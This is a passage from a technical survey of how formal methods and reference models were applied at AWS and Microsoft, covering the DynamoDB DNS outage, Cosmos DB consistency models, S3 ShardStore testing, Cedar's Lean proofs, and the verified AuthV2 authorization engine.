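2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's main name with no addresses.

The software could not recover from this state, so engineers had to repair the entries by hand.

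Amazon's 2022 paper on DynamoDB, which Markus Kuppe quotes in the mailing-list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, reports a TLA+ specification of the database's core replication protocol. DNS management is a separate system. In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said of DNS management, "we didn't have a formal model for this system".

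The team wrote a TLA+ model after the outage, with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q. They worked from old design documents and code comments, and found that the original design was correct. Over time, the code had departed from it in small details. Craig Howard therefore said that a model written at the beginning would not necessarily have prevented the outage. The team then used Q to compare the model with the production code. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications in the model, but others had led to the failure.

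Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, built a model from outside the company, starting from Younas's (2025) version for another model checker. The model checked the simple property that the system must never delete the plan in use. The first draft treated an Enactor's work as one step, so the failure could not occur in the model. When Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, TLC found the failure. As with ZooKeeper, this shows that a correct property is of little use if the model's steps are too coarse. Both modellers already knew what had happened, so their success doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen the right steps before the outage.

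The trouble continued after engineers restored the addresses. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, has a manager that must regularly renew its hold on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When the database returned, the manager tried to renew so many holds that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely resembles the cycle of retries that Newcombe and colleagues said in 2014 they could not predict with their models. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the manager, and EC2 did not recover fully until the following afternoon.

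## Azure Cosmos DB: writing down what customers can observe

The AWS engineers mostly modelled how their services work inside, but people who build programs on a cloud database need to know what answers it might give them. Microsoft has published two generations of TLA+ models that describe this for Cosmos DB, a database that keeps copies of its data in several regions of the world. Because the service was already running and Microsoft had already described its behaviour in English, the second model could be compared with the documentation, with what an engineer who worked on the database knew, and with a serious outage.

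### Five levels and the older models

A new write takes time to reach every copy, so two customers who read the same item at the same moment can get different answers. Cosmos DB offers five consistency levels, from strongest to weakest:

- Strong: reads and writes are linearizable, so everyone gets the latest confirmed write.
- Bounded staleness: reads may be out of date, but only by a set number of writes or a set time.
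- Session: a client that presents a session token, which records how far it has read and written, always sees its own writes. Other clients may see them later.
- Consistent prefix: Microsoft originally promised that readers would never see writes out of order.
- Eventual: reads may be out of date by any amount, but the copies eventually agree.

An administrator chooses one level for all writes to a database. Each read can use that level or a weaker one.

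Murat Demirbas worked on the first models while on sabbatical with the Cosmos DB team. *TLA+ Specifications of the Consistency Guarantees Provided by Cosmos DB* (Demirbas, 2018) explains that the models were meant to help customers understand the guarantees, so they left out the database's internals. The most general model gives each region a log of writes. Clients add writes to these logs and read the newest entry in their own region, and a separate step merges one region's log into another's. *Thinking in TLA+* (Demirbas, 2026) adds that modelling the database engine itself would have produced too many states to search.

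Microsoft treated these models as authoritative. Its documentation cited them for the exact meaning of the five levels, and Microsoft advertised "provable consistency guarantees" in a technical overview. But the general model cannot represent the data loss that can happen when a region of a real database fails. It also never lets an older entry replace the newest one in a region's log, so a client in the model can never read a new value and then an old one, although customers of the real service could.

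### The 2022 model

*Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* presents a replacement by Finn Hackett, a doctoral student, Joshua Rowe, a principal engineer on Cosmos DB, and Markus Kuppe of Microsoft Research. It took two person-months and is 390 lines long, including comments and blank lines. It does not mention servers or regions. The database's state consists of four variables:

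- `log` is the sequence of all writes stored anywhere.
- `readIndex` is a position in the log. Every copy of the database has all the writes up to that point.
- `commitIndex` is a position at or after `readIndex`. A majority of copies worldwide have the writes up to that point, so the database can't lose them.
- `epoch` counts failovers, when the database recovers from a failure and may lose recent writes.

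Replication can move either index forward at any time. A failover can remove any number of writes from the end of the log, back as far as `commitIndex`, and it adds 1 to `epoch`.

A write first enters the log, and the client may later get confirmation that it succeeded. If the database uses strong consistency for writes, the confirmation has to wait until `commitIndex` reaches the write.

Every read follows the same rule, but its starting position depends on the consistency level. The read may return the latest value at or before the starting position, or "not found" if there is none. At every level except strong, it may also return any value after that position. Strong reads start at `commitIndex`, and eventual reads start at `readIndex`.

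The models' public repository, *azure cosmos tla*, includes an example of this. Suppose a client has written A and then B to the same key, with `commitIndex` at 1 and `readIndex` at 0. A strong read starts at position 1, where the latest value is A, so it must return A. An eventual read starts at position 0, before any writes, so it may return "not found", A or B. Once both indexes reach 2, either kind of read must return B.

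A bounded staleness read also starts at `commitIndex`, so in this example it can return A or B. A session read starts at `readIndex` or at the position in the client's token, whichever is later. If the client holds a token from writing B, it must get B. The token also records the epoch, and after a failover the model does not allow any read with an old token.

### What the model checker covered

The three authors wrote 10 liveness and 14 safety properties, taken from the documentation, the older models and their own design. For example, they require that every write eventually succeeds or fails, and that strong reads never go back to an older value. TLC searched every state reachable with logs of up to six writes, and also tried random sequences of up to 100 steps. In a separate check, it compared strong reads and writes with a simple table that changes one entry at a time, much like IronKV's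 specification.

Some of these searches were still too big, despite their small size. According to a comment in the repository, TLC runs out of memory when checking whether a session always sees its own writes, but the property "probably holds". A short argument supports this. Within one epoch the log only grows, so a write at position 5 stays there. Any later token from the same session points to position 5 or beyond, so a read with that token can't return anything older than that write. After a failover, a read with the old token gets no answer.

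The new model was also checked with TLC to confirm that it allows everything the older general model allowed. The repository's settings for this check cover two regions with two clients each, one key, no failovers and only about five operations. Even an unlimited version would be weak evidence for the new model, because a model that allowed every possible answer would pass too. The check can catch cases where the new model accidentally forbids something the older one allowed, which is the more dangerous mistake in a description for customers. If the model allows an answer that never occurs, a customer may write unnecessary code to handle it, but if it forbids an answer that does occur, the customer's program may fail.

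### An engineer's corrections

Hackett and Kuppe started from the documentation and repeatedly asked Rowe what was wrong with their draft. They continued until Rowe had no more corrections and the model produced strange behaviour that the real database could also produce.

The most important correction concerned strong writes. Each copy of the database starts serving a write as soon as it arrives, but an early draft treated the whole write as a single step that no reader could see half finished. Rowe noticed the mistake when the others described one of its consequences. Changing the model and rechecking the affected properties took two or three days. As with seL4, discussing what the specification implied exposed an error that was hard to see in the specification itself.

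After that, the model allowed several things that the authors suspected were mistakes. In each case the behaviour turned out to be real:

- An eventual read can return a strong write that is still in progress. In the example above, a customer could read B, and a failover could then remove it before the database had confirmed it to anyone.
- A write can take effect after the client has received an error. Cosmos DB may finish copying the data even if the confirmation never reaches the client, and later even strong reads return the new value. A program that takes the error to mean that nothing changed will be wrong.
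- Bounded staleness reads lose their limit if the database uses strong writes. Cosmos DB enforces the limit by refusing new writes when too many are unfinished, and it does this only when writes use bounded staleness. With a limit of two and three strong writes in progress, a bounded staleness read could return any of the three values or "not found".

These confirmations are good evidence because Hackett and colleagues can explain how the database produces each result. However, the confirmations come from one team's knowledge of its own system, and Rowe also co-wrote the paper. Like any reader of a specification, Rowe would have found omissions harder to notice.

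Nobody compared the model with the running code. The authors judged trace validation impractical for software as large and complex as Cosmos DB, though a different Microsoft team later used it on its own record-keeping system. They acknowledge that only manual review could find any error left in the model.

### Two problems in the documentation

Microsoft's documentation used to illustrate consistent prefix with a client that writes A, B and C in that order. It said readers would never see A and then C, or B, A and then C.

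The first sequence can occur in almost any database if a reader gets A, the client writes B and C, and the reader then reads again. The second is more surprising, but the example above already allows part of it. The model uses the same rule for consistent prefix as for eventual consistency, so one read can return B and the next can return A.

Hackett and colleagues also worked out how this could happen on real machines. Suppose there are five copies and a write succeeds once three have it. A reaches copies 1, 2 and 3, and B reaches copies 1, 4 and 5. If the first read goes to copy 5 and the second to copy 2, the client gets B and then A. The same problem can occur with the sets of four copies that Microsoft now describes, where a write also needs three. If A reaches copies 1, 2 and 3, and B reaches copies 2, 3 and 4, then reading copy 4 and then copy 1 gives B and then A.

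The second problem was a set of 13 statements about how guarantees depended on the region a client used. In twelve, the guarantee was either consistent prefix or eventual consistency, which had just turned out to be equivalent. The thirteenth was that bounded staleness was as good as strong consistency for clients that read in the region where they wrote. This is usually true, but if that region fails, another region that lacks some of the latest writes may take over.

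The paper raises the possibility that Microsoft could delete all 13 statements. Microsoft rewrote the description of consistent prefix and confirmed the paper's reasoning for single reads and writes, but kept the statements at the time because of transactions, which the model leaves out. A transaction groups several writes so that they all take effect or none do. Suppose one transaction creates version 1 of two documents, and another updates both to version 2. A consistent prefix read of both documents never returns version 1 of one and version 2 of the other. The two levels therefore differ for transactions, and a correct result about the model could have led to a mistake in the documentation if nobody had checked what the model covered.

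As of May 2026, the documentation says that single-document writes under consistent prefix "see eventual consistency", and the 13 statements are gone. But it doesn't mention two of the behaviours that Rowe confirmed. It tells users of strong consistency that a client never sees an uncommitted write, without warning that the client can see one if it chooses a weaker level for a read. It also doesn't explain that a write can succeed after the client has received an error.

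The documentation also still refers readers to the TLA+ repository for "precise definitions". The public copy examined here, *azure cosmos tla*, contains both generations of models, but its front page introduces only the older ones and repeats the old description of consistent prefix. Someone looking for the authoritative definition could easily find the old one, which Microsoft has since corrected.

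### The 28-day outage

The project began because of an outage in another Azure service that stored data in Cosmos DB. It affected thousands of subscriptions over 28 days, and a customer discovered it only on about the 26th. Most requests still worked, so the service's overall error rate looked normal. Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2023), in *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, describe how a job failed:

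1. A server called the dispatcher wrote the job's details to Cosmos DB and received confirmation.
2. The dispatcher put a message with the job's key in a queue.
3. Another server, the worker, took the message and looked up the key.
4. Cosmos DB replied that there was nothing there.

Engineers found that a recent performance improvement had shortened the time between the first and third steps. They reversed the improvement and the errors stopped, but they could not explain precisely why it had caused them. The service's owners began a redesign that would take several years.

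The database used session consistency, but the two servers did not share a session token, so the worker's reads had only the guarantees of eventual consistency. In the model, the dispatcher's write is at position 1, `commitIndex` is 1 and `readIndex` is 0. The worker has no token, so its read starts at position 0 and may return "not found". This failure had always been possible, but before the change the data almost always arrived in time. Hackett and Kuppe point out in *Turning an incident report into a design issue with TLA+* that reversing the change made the failure less likely without fixing its cause.

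Their fix puts the dispatcher's token in the message. In simplified form, the changes to the model are:

```
Dispatcher
- serviceBus := <<"taskKey">>
+ serviceBus := <<[taskKey |-> "taskKey", token |-> dispatcherToken]>>

Worker
- SessionConsistencyRead(NoSessionToken, taskKey)
+ SessionConsistencyRead(msg.token, msg.taskKey)
```

The token points to position 1, so the worker's read now starts there and has to return the job's details. TLC found no further failures, but this check ran with failovers switched off. If a failover happened between the write and the read, the token would expire and the job's details might be lost, so a real worker would still need to handle that case.

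Modelling the incident took about one day because the model of Cosmos DB already existed. The owner of the incident report agreed with the explanation, which the engineers had suspected but had not been able to demonstrate. Hackett and colleagues believe that a model would have saved a lot of time during the investigation. That is plausible, but they already knew about the outage when they modelled it, as did the people who modelled AWS's DNS failure. Hackett and colleagues propose the token change but do not report that Azure adopted it.

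Cosmos DB had worked as designed, but another team had used it incorrectly. Microsoft describes session consistency as the most widely used level, and now documents that the guarantee depends on having a single writer session or sharing the token.

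## Executable reference models in Amazon S3 and Cedar

Two teams at AWS wrote their specifications as ordinary programs and made comparing them with the production software part of their daily work, a check that nobody did for the Cosmos DB model. An executable reference model is meant to give the same answers as the production software, but it leaves out the code that makes that software fast or robust, so it is short enough to read. A test tool runs both programs on the same random inputs, and engineers investigate every difference, which may come from a mistake in the production code, a mistake in the model, or a question that nobody had settled.

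### A hash map in place of a storage node

ShardStore runs on the machines that hold S3's hard disks and stores pieces of customers' files under keys. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt and colleagues give its size as about 44,000 lines of Rust, not counting tests. Much of its complexity comes from how it uses disks. ShardStore adds data only at the end of a region of disk, so deleting something leaves a gap. A background task called reclamation recovers the space by copying data still in use to another region and then resetting the first.

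ShardStore's index finds data by its key. The index's reference model is a hash map, which stores values by key in memory. The model has no disk, so reclamation does nothing in it. ShardStore's reference models total 450 lines.

One bug the tests caught was an off-by-one error in reclamation that affected data close in size to a disk page. The invented sequence below shows how a test could expose such an error, assuming that a page holds 4,096 bytes and that the error makes reclamation skip the affected data.

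| Operation | Hash map afterwards | ShardStore afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Put 4,095 bytes under key 1 | Key 1 | Key 1 |
| Put 10 bytes under key 2 | Keys 1 and 2 | Keys 1 and 2 |
| Delete key 2 | Key 1 | Key 1, and a gap on the disk |
| Reclaim | Key 1 | Nothing |

The test compares the contents after every operation, so it fails at the fourth step. Nobody had to write a rule about reclamation, because the hash map already implies that background tasks must not change what a customer can read.

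If the tool chose every key at random, it would almost never request a key it had stored, so the team made it more likely to reuse earlier keys. They also made it more likely to pick sizes close to the page size. Imitating real customer traffic made no difference. They keep these adjustments to a minimum because each one builds an assumption into the tests, and they wanted the tests to cover cases they had not thought of. They run tens of millions of sequences before each deployment.

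When a sequence fails, the tool repeatedly removes operations and shrinks values while checking that the failure still occurs. It cut one sequence of 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations with one crash.

### Crashes and disk errors

A hash map never loses anything, but a machine that loses power may lose its most recent writes. S3 can tolerate that because it keeps copies on other machines. ShardStore must not, however, report that a write is safely on disk and then lose it. Each write returns a kind of receipt, which other code can check to find out whether the data has reached the disk. The team added crashes to the list of random operations and wrote two rules:

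- If a receipt showed before a crash that a write was on disk, the data must be readable afterwards, unless a later write that also reached the disk replaced it.
- After a normal shutdown, every receipt must show that its write is on disk.

Without the second rule, a store whose receipts never confirmed anything could lose all its data and still pass.

These tests found a bug that occurs only through an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker and a random identifier at the start of each chunk of data and repeats the identifier at the end. The last few bytes of a chunk can spill onto a second page, and a crash can lose that page but not the first. ShardStore then writes a new chunk at the start of the second page. If the new chunk's marker happens to match the lost bytes of the old identifier, the damaged chunk looks complete. Reclamation accepts the damaged chunk, skips the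 new chunk that overlaps it, and loses data that ShardStore had reported as safe. The developer found the bug by running the tests locally, before submitting the code for review.

Disk errors required a looser comparison. One operation may involve three disk accesses, and if one fails, the hash map doesn't show which effects should remain. After an artificial disk error, the test therefore allows ShardStore to return no data, but never wrong data. The team had no such test for a full disk. The model doesn't account for the extra space that real storage needs, so they couldn't use it to distinguish a space leak from a disk that is legitimately full.

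### Operations that overlap

All these tests run one operation at a time, while ShardStore handles many at once, so Bornholt and colleagues wrote separate tests in which a tool controls the order of the steps. One tool, Loom, tries every order but handles only small pieces of code. For larger tests, some with more than a million steps, the team built Shuttle, which tries orders at random.

One Loom test stores values and reads them back while two background tasks run. The first task writes new index data to disk and then records its location. The second, reclamation, discards data that nothing refers to. The test exposed a bug in which reclamation discarded the new index data before the first task had recorded its location, so the task then recorded the location of data that no longer existed. The team fixed this by locking the region that holds the new data until the first task has recorded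 its location.

No test combines crashes with overlapping operations, because the team had not found an effective way to automate such a test. This gap is significant because a busy machine that loses power is likely to be in the middle of several operations.

### What the ShardStore tests found

By 2021 the tests had stopped 16 issues: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving overlapping operations. Most could have lost or corrupted data. The count excludes bugs developers found on their own machines before submitting their code.

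Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. One model was not updated correctly after a crash during reclamation. The other could reuse location identifiers, which other code assumed were unique. That is about one known mistake for every 225 lines of model, compared with one for every 3,100 lines of production code. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable rate, but the seL4 team also found that a short specification can contain more errors than a longer program. A mistake in a model does less harm, because customers never use the model and the tests run it constantly.

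The tests also missed a bug that they should have caught. An engineer had added a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory, but every test made it so large that the code for fetching missing data rarely ran. A later change introduced a bug in that code, and a human reviewer found it. The team now measures which code the tests run.

### Keeping the model up to date

The formal-methods experts first wrote the reference models in specialised modelling languages. They switched to Rust after talking with the engineers who would have to maintain the models. Writing them in Rust also let engineers use the models as stand-ins when testing other parts of ShardStore. For example, code that needs an index can run on the hash map that models it. An engineer who adds a feature therefore often has to update the model to get the ordinary tests working.

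Three experts spent 21 person-months on the initial work. After that, engineers with no background in formal methods made almost all the updates to the models. The models and tests together are about a fifth as long as the production code. Bornholt and colleagues cite other verified storage systems whose proofs were three to ten times as long as the code. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), a survey, concludes that formal analysis of crashes takes a lot of manual modelling and does not readily scale to complete production systems.

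Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, call ShardStore the company's most notable example of lightweight formal methods. According to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026), AWS has moved S3's disk storage code to Rust and uses automated proofs to check that consistency still holds whenever engineers change S3's index code. The announcement does not give a new bug count.

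### Cedar's model and its theorems

Cedar's engine has a simpler job than a storage node. It receives a request, a set of rules and some data about users and resources, and returns "allow" or "deny". *Cedar* (2024) explains that the designers shaped the language so that tools could analyse its rules exactly. They could also drop features that were hard to define, which the engineers who verified AWS's older policy language could not do.

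Suppose a to-do-list program has one rule that permits people to do anything with lists they own, and another that forbids interns from deleting lists. An intern who tries to delete their own list satisfies both rules. The model decides such cases in a few lines of Lean, which amount to this:

```
if no forbid rule is satisfied
   and at least one permit rule is satisfied
then allow
else deny
```

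*How We Built Cedar* gives the size of Cedar's whole reference model as 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production Rust code. The Rust code includes optimisations, detailed error messages and a parser, which turns the text of a rule into a form the engine can use. In the tests, the model takes a median of 6 microseconds to decide a request, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

The team proved seven properties of the model:

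1. If any forbid rule is satisfied, the answer is "deny".
2. If no permit rule is satisfied, the answer is "deny".
3. If the answer is "allow", some permit rule was satisfied.
4. The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
5. The engine can safely skip rules that its selection step finds irrelevant to the request.
6. A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a user with a number.
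7. Every function finishes.

The second and third properties are equivalent, because "allow" and "deny" are the only possible answers. The sixth, which concerns the validator, was the hardest to prove. Before anyone relies on the rules, the validator checks them against a schema, which describes the kinds of users and resources and their attributes. Proofs about the validator account for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

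The team first wrote the model in Dafny. A Cedar design proposal explains that they moved to Lean because it was better suited to proofs about the language as a whole, such as the one about the validator. They retired the Dafny version in March 2024. Lean's *Test "cedar"* shows that several other proof checkers have since accepted the Lean proofs, but this is no evidence that the theorems are the right ones.

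### Bugs from proof and bugs from testing

To test the Rust code, a tool first generates a schema, then data that fits it, then rules and a request that refer to that data. If it generated these separately, most rules would mention users or attributes that didn't exist. Even with this approach, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false". The team added another generator that reduced that share to 9.7%.

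| Method | Bugs found | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proving properties | 4 | The validator |
| Comparing the Rust with the model | 10 | 6 in deciding requests, 4 in the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust directly | 11 | 6 in the parser, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the validator |

The team counts the four bugs from the first method as improvements to Cedar's design. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, and the team found the bug while trying to write that proof. Random testing had missed the bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it.

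In its list of the ten differences between the programs, the team describes only one as the model's mistake. The model rejected "::" when reading an internet address, although it is valid. Two more were mistakes in the Rust code. For the other seven, the team describes how the programs differed but doesn't always make clear which was right. For example, the Rust code accepted addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not.

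Testing also missed nine bugs that the team later found in other ways. Three needed inputs that the tool never happened to produce, three involved malformed text or schemas that it was not built to generate, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. One of the first three was a mistake in the Rust implementation of `in`, the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. This is one of the most basic operations in Cedar, so running many tests is weak evidence that they cover what matters.

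The project now runs many more tests. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million comparisons between the Rust code and the model each night. The team also continues to adjust what it generates. A 2026 change, cited in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026), reduced the size of the generated hierarchies of entity types.

### A second tool built the same way

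AWS also runs a service that analyses Cedar rules, for example to check whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. It translates the rules into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. A mistake in the translation could make the service report that two sets are equivalent when they aren't. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a Lean version of the translation, with a proof that the results are correct if the solver is.

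The framework's models took 158 hours to write, and its proofs took 505. Five analyses using the framework then took less than an hour to write, in 39 lines, and another seven hours to prove correct. The proofs caught subtle bugs in the code that simplifies the formulas. Developers then rewrote the framework and the analyses in Rust for production, and they compare the two versions daily with random tests.

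### When both programs are wrong

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that Cedar's tests only sample the match between model and code. Its alternative is to generate the enforcement code from the specification and prove that the two correspond, which works for a narrower language than Cedar. That would have prevented the mistake with `in` if the specification was right, but generated code reproduces any mistake in its specification. Writing two programs by hand gives people two chances to notice a problem, unless they misunderstand it the same way both times.

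An early, unreleased version of Cedar had an operation that returned the size of a string, but the model and the Rust code measured size differently. A French flag emoji, for instance, is one visible character, but it is made of two code points, the units of the Unicode standard, and takes up eight bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding. The tests exposed the difference, and the team removed the operation because they decided it would confuse users more than help them. If both programmers had counted bytes, every test would have passed and the operation might have reached customers.

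Shared misunderstandings are more likely when the same people write both programs, when both follow the same ambiguous document, or when someone writes one by reading the other. If a programmer has copied one program's logic into the other, agreement mostly shows that the copy is accurate.

Theorems give some protection because they state requirements separately from both programs. If the model and the Rust both let a permit rule override a forbid rule, comparing them would not reveal the mistake, but the first of the seven properties would be impossible to prove. The ShardStore team had only begun to experiment with proofs about their models, for example that a key disappears only when someone deletes it. They needed such proofs less because almost any programmer understands what a hash map does.

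A true theorem can also mislead a reader. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a request. Suppose a rule forbids deleting a list if its `locked` attribute is true, and one list lacks that attribute. The forbid rule causes an error, so it isn't "satisfied", and the owner can delete the list if another rule permits it. The first property still holds, and the model and the Rust code agree. Users can avoid this by running the validator, but someone who has read only that "forbid overrides permit" might not realise that they need to.

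Readable models help more people notice problems like these. ShardStore's engineers can read theirs without learning a new language. Cedar's developers need some Lean, though Torlak reports that a developer new to Lean took eight days to extend the verified analyses to cover dates and times. Adding the same feature to Cedar's main model had taken 26 days, partly because the feature's written proposal was ambiguous and the team had to refine it. According to slides by luxas.dev, a Cedar feature can't leave experimental status until it has a Lean model and passes the random tests, so the team has to settle such ambiguities while it can still change the feature.

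## AWS access control: a specification recovered from running code

The Cedar team could settle an ambiguous feature before customers relied on it, but AWS could no longer do that with the engine that controls access to its own cloud. After about a decade of use, customers had built their security around the engine's access decisions. Changing one could lock people out of their own data or let strangers in. AWS had plenty of documentation, but the running Java code was the closest thing it had to an authoritative specification.

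### How the engine decides

Customers control access by writing policies, which consist of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources by certain principals, such as users or accounts, and it may include a condition. This policy simplifies an example from AWS's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020):

```
Statement 1   Allow
  Principal:  account 111
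  Action:     read a file
  Resource:   my-bucket/*

Statement 2   Deny
  Principal:  anyone
  Action:     anything
  Resource:   my-bucket/*
  Condition:  the request comes from a network other than vpc-abc
```

A request identifies a principal, an action and a resource, and includes context such as the network it came from. Chakarov and colleagues specify the same rule as Cedar's, except that theirs has two kinds of denial. The answer is ExplicitDeny if any deny statement matches, and ImplicitDeny if no statement matches. Suppose account 111 asks to read `my-bucket/report.pdf` from the network vpc-xyz. Both statements match, so the answer is ExplicitDeny, even though the first statement allows the request. If the same request comes from vpc-abc, only the first statement matches and the answer is Allow. If account 222 sends it from vpc-abc, neither statement matches and the answer is ImplicitDeny.

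The hard part is deciding whether a statement matches, which can involve wildcards, dates and network addresses. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* (McLaughlin, 2022) reports that the guide to the policy language is 111 pages long and that one request can involve dozens of policies.

### Zelkova: policies as formulas

The engine handles one request at a time, but a customer may want to know whether any stranger could read a file. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) described Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to solvers such as Z3.

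Their example is a folder of course files called cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. If p is the principal and r is the file, the formulas are:

X: (p = students ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y: (r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = answers)

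Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". To check whether Y permits everything that X does, the solver searches for a request that satisfies X but not Y. There is none, so X is no more permissive than Y. The reverse search finds a stranger's request for the class roster, which satisfies Y but not X. Policy Y makes the folder public, which its writer probably didn't intend.

Customers can state a security requirement as another policy. Suppose a university wants people to read its files only from its own network. It writes a policy that allows reading only from that network and allows all other actions from anywhere. If Zelkova finds that the real policy is no more permissive than this one, the real policy meets the university's requirement.

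Zelkova also has built-in checks, for example for public access. AWS had to invent a separate specification for these, because it had to decide what "public" means. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), a policy counts as public if it grants access beyond a small set of the accounts, networks and users it names as trusted.

The translation has to get small details right. The pattern `ab*bc` matches text that starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", as long as the two parts don't overlap. The text "abc" doesn't match because both parts would use the same b, so Zelkova's formula has to exclude it explicitly. If the formula and the engine disagreed about such a case, Zelkova could report that a policy was safe when it wasn't.

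Backes and colleagues explain the translation in detail but report no comparison with the real engine. Barnett and colleagues later wrote that AWS had used Zelkova in production for over seven years and tested it heavily, but they don't describe those tests. They did test their own model of how several policies combine, which uses Zelkova for each policy. In one of their examples, a role called Ace in account 111 requests a file that belongs to account 222. The file's owner must grant access to account 111, and account 111 must pass that access on to Ace. Analysing only the owner's policy would give the wrong answer, because that policy doesn't mention Ace.

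The model agreed with the engine on all of the roughly 1,500 test cases. The cases covered the ways that policies of different types can allow, deny or ignore a request, but not the many ways of writing each policy. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the model combines policies correctly, but weak evidence that it gets details like `ab*bc` right. Long use in production is some evidence about those details, but a wrong "safe" answer may go unnoticed for years.

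### Recovering the specification

By 2019 AWS had decided that reviews and tests no longer gave enough confidence to change the engine quickly. Chakarov and colleagues first considered verifying the existing engine, which they call AuthV1, but the available tools did not work well on its Java code, so they wrote a replacement, AuthV2, in Dafny. The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into the specification, implementation and proofs, a third into a compiler, and a third into testing and validation.

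To write the specification, the team read AuthV1's code and AWS's internal and public documentation. They wanted to run the specification so they could compare it with AuthV1 before proving anything. In early 2020 Dafny had no compiler to Java, so they wrote a temporary version in Scala, a language that works with Java. It was about 1,100 lines long and took two months.

The team ran AuthV1's existing tests on this version and then compared the two programs on random inputs. As with Cedar, fully random policies and requests would rarely have matched, so the team wrote generators that made matches likely. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83% of instructions and 72% of branches and had exposed 13 differences, and the team had corrected the specification each time. Verification produced useful feedback of this kind only much later in the project.

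They then moved the specification to Dafny and made it more exact. The Scala version had relied on a library to match wildcards, while the Dafny version defines matching from scratch:

- Empty text matches an empty pattern or one made entirely of stars.
- An empty pattern doesn't match any other text.
- If the pattern starts with a star, remove either the star or the first character of the text. The pattern matches if either choice leads to a match.
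- Otherwise, the first characters must be the same, or the pattern must start with `?`, and the rest must match.

Take the pattern `a*c` and the text "abc". The first letters agree, which leaves `*c` and "bc". Removing the star leaves `c` and "bc", which don't match. Removing the b instead leaves `*c` and "c", and removing the star now gives a match.

This definition is ten lines of Dafny and easy to check, but it can be extremely slow because each star creates two possibilities at every step. The production version is much faster but is 220 lines long, half of them annotations for the proof. Dafny proved that the two always give the same answer, so a reviewer who wants to know what a wildcard means can read the short one.

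The team also proved 52 lemmas, which are statements that follow from the specification. One is that if any matching statement is a deny, the answer is ExplicitDeny. Another is that two stars in a row mean the same as one. Others concern letter case and combinations of conditions. Several correspond to promises in the documentation, so they are partly independent of the old code. If AuthV1 had sometimes let an allow override a deny, the team could not have proved the first lemma from a faithful specification.

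But the first lemma applies only to statements that match. If the specification's matching rules wrongly excluded a deny statement, the lemma would still be true and the engine might allow the request. Lemmas about general principles are therefore a poor way to find mistakes in the details of matching.

### Java that reviewers could read

AuthV2 had to run as Java inside a larger system, and the people who operated AuthV1 did not know Dafny. Dafny's standard compiler produces slow, hard-to-read Java, so the team wrote its own compiler for a restricted part of the language. The Java it produces looks like a line-by-line translation of the Dafny. Engineers could review this Java like any other code at Amazon, which Chakarov and colleagues say was crucial to winning the engineers' trust.

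| Part of AuthV2 | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Descriptions of Java's libraries | 1,557 |
| Dafny implementation | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

The proof covers the Dafny implementation but not the generated Java, and nobody proved the new compiler correct. The team compared it with Dafny's standard compilers on random programs, which exposed several bugs. They also used another tool to check the generated Java for errors such as null pointers. The 1,557 lines about Java's libraries are also unproved assumptions. McLaughlin considers it an advantage that engineers can edit the generated Java directly in an emergency, but the proof would not cover such an edit.

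### Shadow testing

The team's generated inputs might still have missed rare situations that mattered to customers, so the team used shadow testing throughout 2023. AuthV1 continued to decide each real request. AuthV2 evaluated the same request without affecting the outcome, and the system reported any difference between the two answers. The team began with 0.1% of requests and raised the share to 100% as differences became rarer.

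Shadow testing exposed seven mismatches, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to simplify the proofs, reasoning that nobody could need such precision because a policy change can take seconds to spread around the world. But AuthV1 used milliseconds. Suppose a policy allows access up to and including 12:00:00.500, and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700. AuthV1 denies the request, but an engine that drops the milliseconds compares 12:00:00 with 12:00:00 and allows it.

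Other mismatches involved unusual wildcards and how computers represent Unicode text. Chakarov and colleagues don't give the details, but an emoji could cause such a mismatch. The wildcard `?` stands for one character, and Java stores many emoji as two units, so two engines could disagree about whether `?` matches an emoji.

The team went through eight versions of AuthV2. The last agreed with AuthV1 on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS launched it in early 2024. The team then reversed the roles, running AuthV1 as the shadow for a month, and switched AuthV1 off after finding no differences. AuthV2 also cut the average time per decision by 65%.

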